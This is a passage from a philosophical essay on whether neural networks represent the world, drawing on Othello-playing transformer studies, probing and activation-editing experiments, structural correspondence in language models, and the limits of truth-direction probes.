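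The match itself may be partly due to chance. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, which proves that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported matches disappeared, though some of the more local ones remained. They call their view "Aristotelian", but not in Jacobson's sense.

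The third method is to change an activation while the network is running and see what happens to the output. Only this method shows that the activation affects the output. But a gun's firing pin also affects what the gun does without representing anything, so it matters how changing the activation affects the output.

### A network that never saw a board

Othello is a board game for two players on 64 squares. A player has to place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of her own. Those discs then change to her colour. Suppose that part of a row looks like this when it is my turn:

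mine, yours, empty

I can play on the empty square and capture your disc. If the middle disc were mine, this row wouldn't allow the move.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in an Othello game. They generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, and gave the network each game as a list of the squares played. The network received no board or rules. Each square was one of 60 words, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4.

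After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy using only games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then tested whether the state of the board could be read from the network's activations. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer of the network. Probes with an extra layer, which can learn more complicated rules, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe's own learning doesn't fully explain its accuracy on the trained one.

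Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network doesn't keep track of black and white so much as "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to whoever moves next. Let *s* be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does, and let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

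*m* = *s* × *c*

is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the activations contain *s* and *m*, the colour is *s* × *m*, and no weighted sum of *s* and *m* gives their product. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

A probe's success therefore depends on the labels the researcher chooses. But a fact about the network, rather than the researcher's choice, explains why one set of labels works so much better than the other.

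Li and colleagues also changed the network's activations until their probe decoded a different state for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. Without the edit, the average would have been 2.68. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

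These results are better evidence of a map than the finding that mice licked when light activated their place cells, because an edit's effect depends on the rest of the board. Changing "yours" to "mine" in the row above removes a move, but the same change elsewhere can create one, which a trigger with a fixed effect couldn't do.

### How much of the board does it use?

The network seems to use other methods alongside the board state encoded in its activations. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read correctly. Most empty squares may be legal when the board is nearly full, so a simpler method could be good enough. But edits to the encoded board still worked late in the game, which suggests that the network was still using it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based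 Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) similarly finds that many units follow compact rules of the game, and that changing them alters the predictions in expected ways, but that more distributed computation happens alongside them.

Later researchers disagree about how much the original results show. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that probes can pick up accidental correlations, so they compared networks. They trained seven language models on Othello. After training on all the synthetic games, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When a model had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for simple transformations that would turn one model's activations into another's, and reported that the models had learned very similar features of the board. They consider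 this stronger evidence than the probes. The similarity suggests that the result isn't a quirk of one network, but it doesn't show whether the networks use a representation of the board or only some other pattern in the moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, are more sceptical. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns something new. To test this, they randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board, trained networks further on a few examples, and looked at their answers for other games. Their *transformer*, the same type of network as Li's, gave the same answer for two sequences leading to the same board about 70% of the time. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello did equally well.

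Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to output the board itself. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real board. They conclude that these networks often recover "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

It is easy to see how that could happen. Compare these rows:

mine, mine, yours, empty

mine, yours, yours, empty

I can play on the empty square in either case, so a network could get the second disc wrong and still get the move right.

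The two sets of results are compatible. Nanda's probes show what is in the activations of one trained network, while Vafa's tests show what networks pick up when they continue to learn. A network's activations could carry information about the whole board even if new learning doesn't use it. But Vafa's results make it harder to assume that the activations *represent* the board rather than just carry information about it.

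### Does the network exhibit the board?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy in which a creature seems to be following a game of Othello and keeps calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. Someone later finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the current position. It would be natural to conclude that the creature is using the seeds to keep track of the game.

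The seeds exhibit the board fairly literally. If three discs are in a row, so are three seeds. The network's activations have no such layout, so if they share anything with the board, it has to be a pattern of relations.

There is some evidence of one. Li and colleagues used the weights of their probes to plot a point for each square, then joined the points for neighbouring squares. For the trained networks, the result looked somewhat like a bent version of the board's grid. The result for an untrained network also looked a little like a grid, so training doesn't explain all of the resemblance. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) broke the board state down into a vector for each square, a vector for each colour, and a rule for combining them. They found that the geometry they recovered matched the board's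 structure.

But the edits don't show that the network uses this geometry, because they change the state of one square and leave the relations between the squares alone. To apply the rules of Othello, the network has to treat some squares as lying in a line. It could do this with units that take input only from those squares, whatever the distances between the squares' vectors. The spatial structure would then be in the connections, and the bent grid might be a side effect, as the layout of V1 might be.

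Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation exploits it. He thinks this helps to explain why transformers can do so much. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each word it has read, and its *attention heads* compare these lists. In a simplified version, they multiply the numbers in matching places and add up the results, which gives the *dot product*:

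(2, 1) · (1, 2) = 2 + 2 = 4

(3, 0) · (0, 3) = 0 + 0 = 0

The two lists in the first pair are more alike by this measure, so more information flows between them.

A *recurrent* network, an older kind, instead combines all its input so far into a single list. If it did this by adding, both pairs would become (3, 3), and it would be impossible to tell which pair had been more alike. Real recurrent networks do more than add, so they may keep more of this information. But Mallory argues that they have no operation that calculates the relation between two words' activations, so that relation doesn't represent anything in them.

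This seems right about that relation, but an activation can represent something without being part of a structural representation. Vafa and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on Othello, and every type of network they trained had top predictions that were legal about 90% of the time or more. So a network can learn to predict mostly legal moves without attention.

Having attention heads doesn't guarantee that a transformer exploits the relation a researcher is studying. Nanda and colleagues found heads that distinguish moves by who made them, taking information only from one player's moves. That is a real relation between moves, but it isn't the bent grid. On Mallory's criterion, researchers would need to find something in the network that responds to how close two squares' vectors are before they could say that this closeness represents closeness on the board.

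### What would it take to have the board wrong?

How the network represents a square depends on what later layers do. If they predict the moves that would be legal with a white disc on C4, then the network is treating C4 as white, and it misrepresents C4 if the moves so far have put a black disc there. We could instead test whether the network is right by comparing a probe's reading with the position the moves have produced, but the probe is the researcher's tool and can be wrong about the network.

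An edited network seems to meet this description. Suppose an experimenter changes C4 in the activations, and the network then predicts a move that is legal on the altered board but illegal in the game. The prediction follows from the altered board in the usual way, so the later layers haven't malfunctioned. To explain why the move is illegal, we have to say that the altered board doesn't match the game.

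Jacobson could answer, as she could about the mice, that the edit only produced an instance of another pattern. But something has to make this game the one the activations represent, just as something has to make a particular maze the one the rat's map represents. The obvious answer is that the network is predicting moves in this game and was trained to make such predictions correctly.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three conditions for representation from Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*: a pattern of activations carries information about a property, the system uses this information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

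The Othello probes are evidence for the first condition, and the edits for the second. The edits are also some evidence for the third, but an error that the network made by itself would be better. Researchers could collect its rare illegal predictions and check whether the board decoded from its activations was also wrong. If correcting the wrong square made the prediction legal, that would be good evidence that the network had misrepresented the board. If the decoded board was right, the mistake happened after the network had represented the board.

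*Representation in large language models* rejects the third condition. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but the paper argues that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representation needn't mention misrepresentation. This is a reasonable view about how to detect representations, but it doesn't follow that something with no way of being wrong could be a representation in the philosopher's sense. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies similar conditions to a small network that judges whether things are the same. When part of the network treats two different inputs as the same and the final answer is wrong, the paper says it is natural to call this misrepresentation, and suggests that it may help explain the wrong answer.

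A stricter critic could, like Miłkowski, demand that the network itself register the error. Wu (2026) makes a similar demand in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishing failures that count as failures within a system's own organisation from mismatches that only an observer would notice. One of Li's results might seem to meet this demand. When the researchers edited a square at one layer, the next layer sometimes changed it back, so they had to repeat the edit at later layers to make it last.

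I doubt this is enough. The later layer also receives information from earlier in the game, which the edit hasn't changed, and may just be adding it to the edited information. If so, nothing in the network detects the conflict. But the result does show that the network has more than one source of information about the same square, which is the sort of arrangement Mamak and Miłkowski think a system needs to discover its errors.

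It is also unclear how much the activations specify. On an account like Shea's, training helps determine what counts as success, and training rewarded the network for predicting moves. Suppose its activations have the wrong colour for the second disc in the two rows above. If nothing depends on the difference, it is hard to see why this would count as an error. The content might be only that the board is one of those on which certain moves are legal.

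However, that square also belongs to a column and perhaps to diagonals, so its colour could matter later in the game. Nanda's probes correctly classified nearly every square, including many that presumably made no difference to the next move. I think the fuller content is more plausible for the network that Li and Nanda studied, though the thinner content may be more plausible for the networks in Vafa's tests.

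### Maps of the world or maps of text

In Othello, the moves determine the state of the board, so a network that has all the moves has enough information to work out that state. A language model, however, learns to predict the next word in ordinary text, which may be wrong about the world.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) warns against inferring representation too quickly from a match. In one of his examples, researchers found that words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations in several language models. This match with the colours could be a coincidence. It could also be a by-product, because the models might be exploiting a match with the *text*, where people use words for similar colours in similar ways.

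Following Shea, Williams asks whether the network's processing is sensitive to the internal relation, and whether the match with this particular thing in the world helps explain the system's success. Distances among a frog's neural states might match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but that match doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

On the first question, Williams cites work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found that language models sometimes turn a country into its capital by adding a vector. The vector that takes a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" also tends to take it from "China" to "Beijing", though in 37% of cases adding it had no effect. So some models seem to use relations of this kind.

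The second question depends on what the network is supposed to do. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" gets the capital wrong, but it correctly predicts what people will write. Williams thinks that a model trained only to predict text succeeds by making probable predictions. Many companies also train their models on people's ratings of the answers, and he thinks this can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

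This second step is less secure, because raters can reward only what seems true to them. If most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney". So the model's task could be to give true answers or to give answers that raters accept, just as the frog's state could be about flies or about small, dark, moving things. One could still argue that raters approve of true answers because they are true, at least when the raters check them carefully.

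Even a model that only has to predict text might do so by using a structure that matches the world rather than the text. Williams proposes an experiment that could show which kind of structure a model uses. He suspects that people mention some countries more often with another city than with the capital, and gives Australia and Sydney as a likely example. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to better fit either the real capitals or the most common word pairs, and see which change improves its performance more.

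He thinks a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close. They found directions in the activations that correlated with latitude and longitude, and shifted each city's activations away from its real position. The models became worse at naming the country each city was in. But Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the facts, although the models had only learned to predict text. They also didn't compare the effect with the effect of disrupting a match with the text. The experiment shows that something important to the answers correlates with location, but not yet that the models represent where cities are.

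### Probes for truth

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained probes that used a network's activations to distinguish legal from illegal moves in Othello. The probes also identified whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, captured nothing, or belonged to the other player. But if someone feeds the network an illegal move and its activations reflect that the move is illegal, the activations contain no error.

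The same distinction matters for probes that try to find out whether a language model treats a statement as true. Three claims are easy to confuse:

1. A model's activations differ for true and false statements.
2. An activation is about whether a statement is true.
3. The activation is itself true or false.

If a state classifies a statement as true or as false, it is correct in two of the four possible cases:

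| Statement | The state classifies it as true | The state classifies it as false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | correct | wrong |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | wrong | correct |

A network state that accompanies a false statement need not itself be false, just as a teacher's cross next to a wrong answer is not itself a mistake.

There is good evidence for the first claim, within limits. One method is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and use the difference as a direction. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) calculates a similar direction for correct answers from only fifty labelled examples. It also describes an earlier finding by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that a truth direction could carry over from one subject to another. But Orgad and colleagues found in 2025 that probes often failed on new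 tasks of a different kind, and concluded that models encode several kinds of truthfulness. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts and fail when a model has to work out intermediate results. They also depend on the layer and on whether researchers ask the model to judge correctness.

The second claim needs more than accurate classification, because other things go with truth. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a direction for truth without labelling any statements, by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Roughly, if *p* is the probability that the probe assigns, it should satisfy

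*p*(statement) + *p*(negation) = 1

But a probe for *what most people believe* could satisfy this just as well. It might assign 0.8 to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and 0.2 to "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", which is consistent. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that probes for truth probably pick up an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested Burns's method and one other in 2023. They found that both failed to generalise in basic ways, and argued that such methods would be unlikely to detect a language model's beliefs even if it had any. This is a serious problem for using a probe as a lie detector. If a model answers "Sydney", a probe that tracks popular opinion would classify the answer as true whether or not anything else in the model had classified it as false.

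Better examples, particularly true statements that most people reject, would help to separate truth from popularity. But a probe that passed this test would show only that the activations contain the information. Harding's second condition requires that the model use it, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* says that the causal role of what its probes detect is unclear. If the activation is about the statement's truth, changing it should affect what the model infers from the statement and how it does other tasks that depend on the statement. An edit that only makes the model say "true" instead of "false" wouldn't be enough, since it might act directly on the choice of word.

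The third claim doesn't follow from the second. The question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" is about whether something is true, but it isn't itself true or false. Similarly, an activation could mark a statement as one to be checked without classifying it as true or false. Or it could contain the statement's content without marking it as true, as when a reader understands a lie without believing it. The activation can be wrong about Sydney only if the model uses it as a verdict on the statement. Suppose a model recommends Sydney to someone who wants to visit Australia's parliament, and changing only this activation makes it recommend Canberra and correct its other answers about the capital. It would then be reasonable to say that the original activation was false, and not just that it accompanied a false statement.
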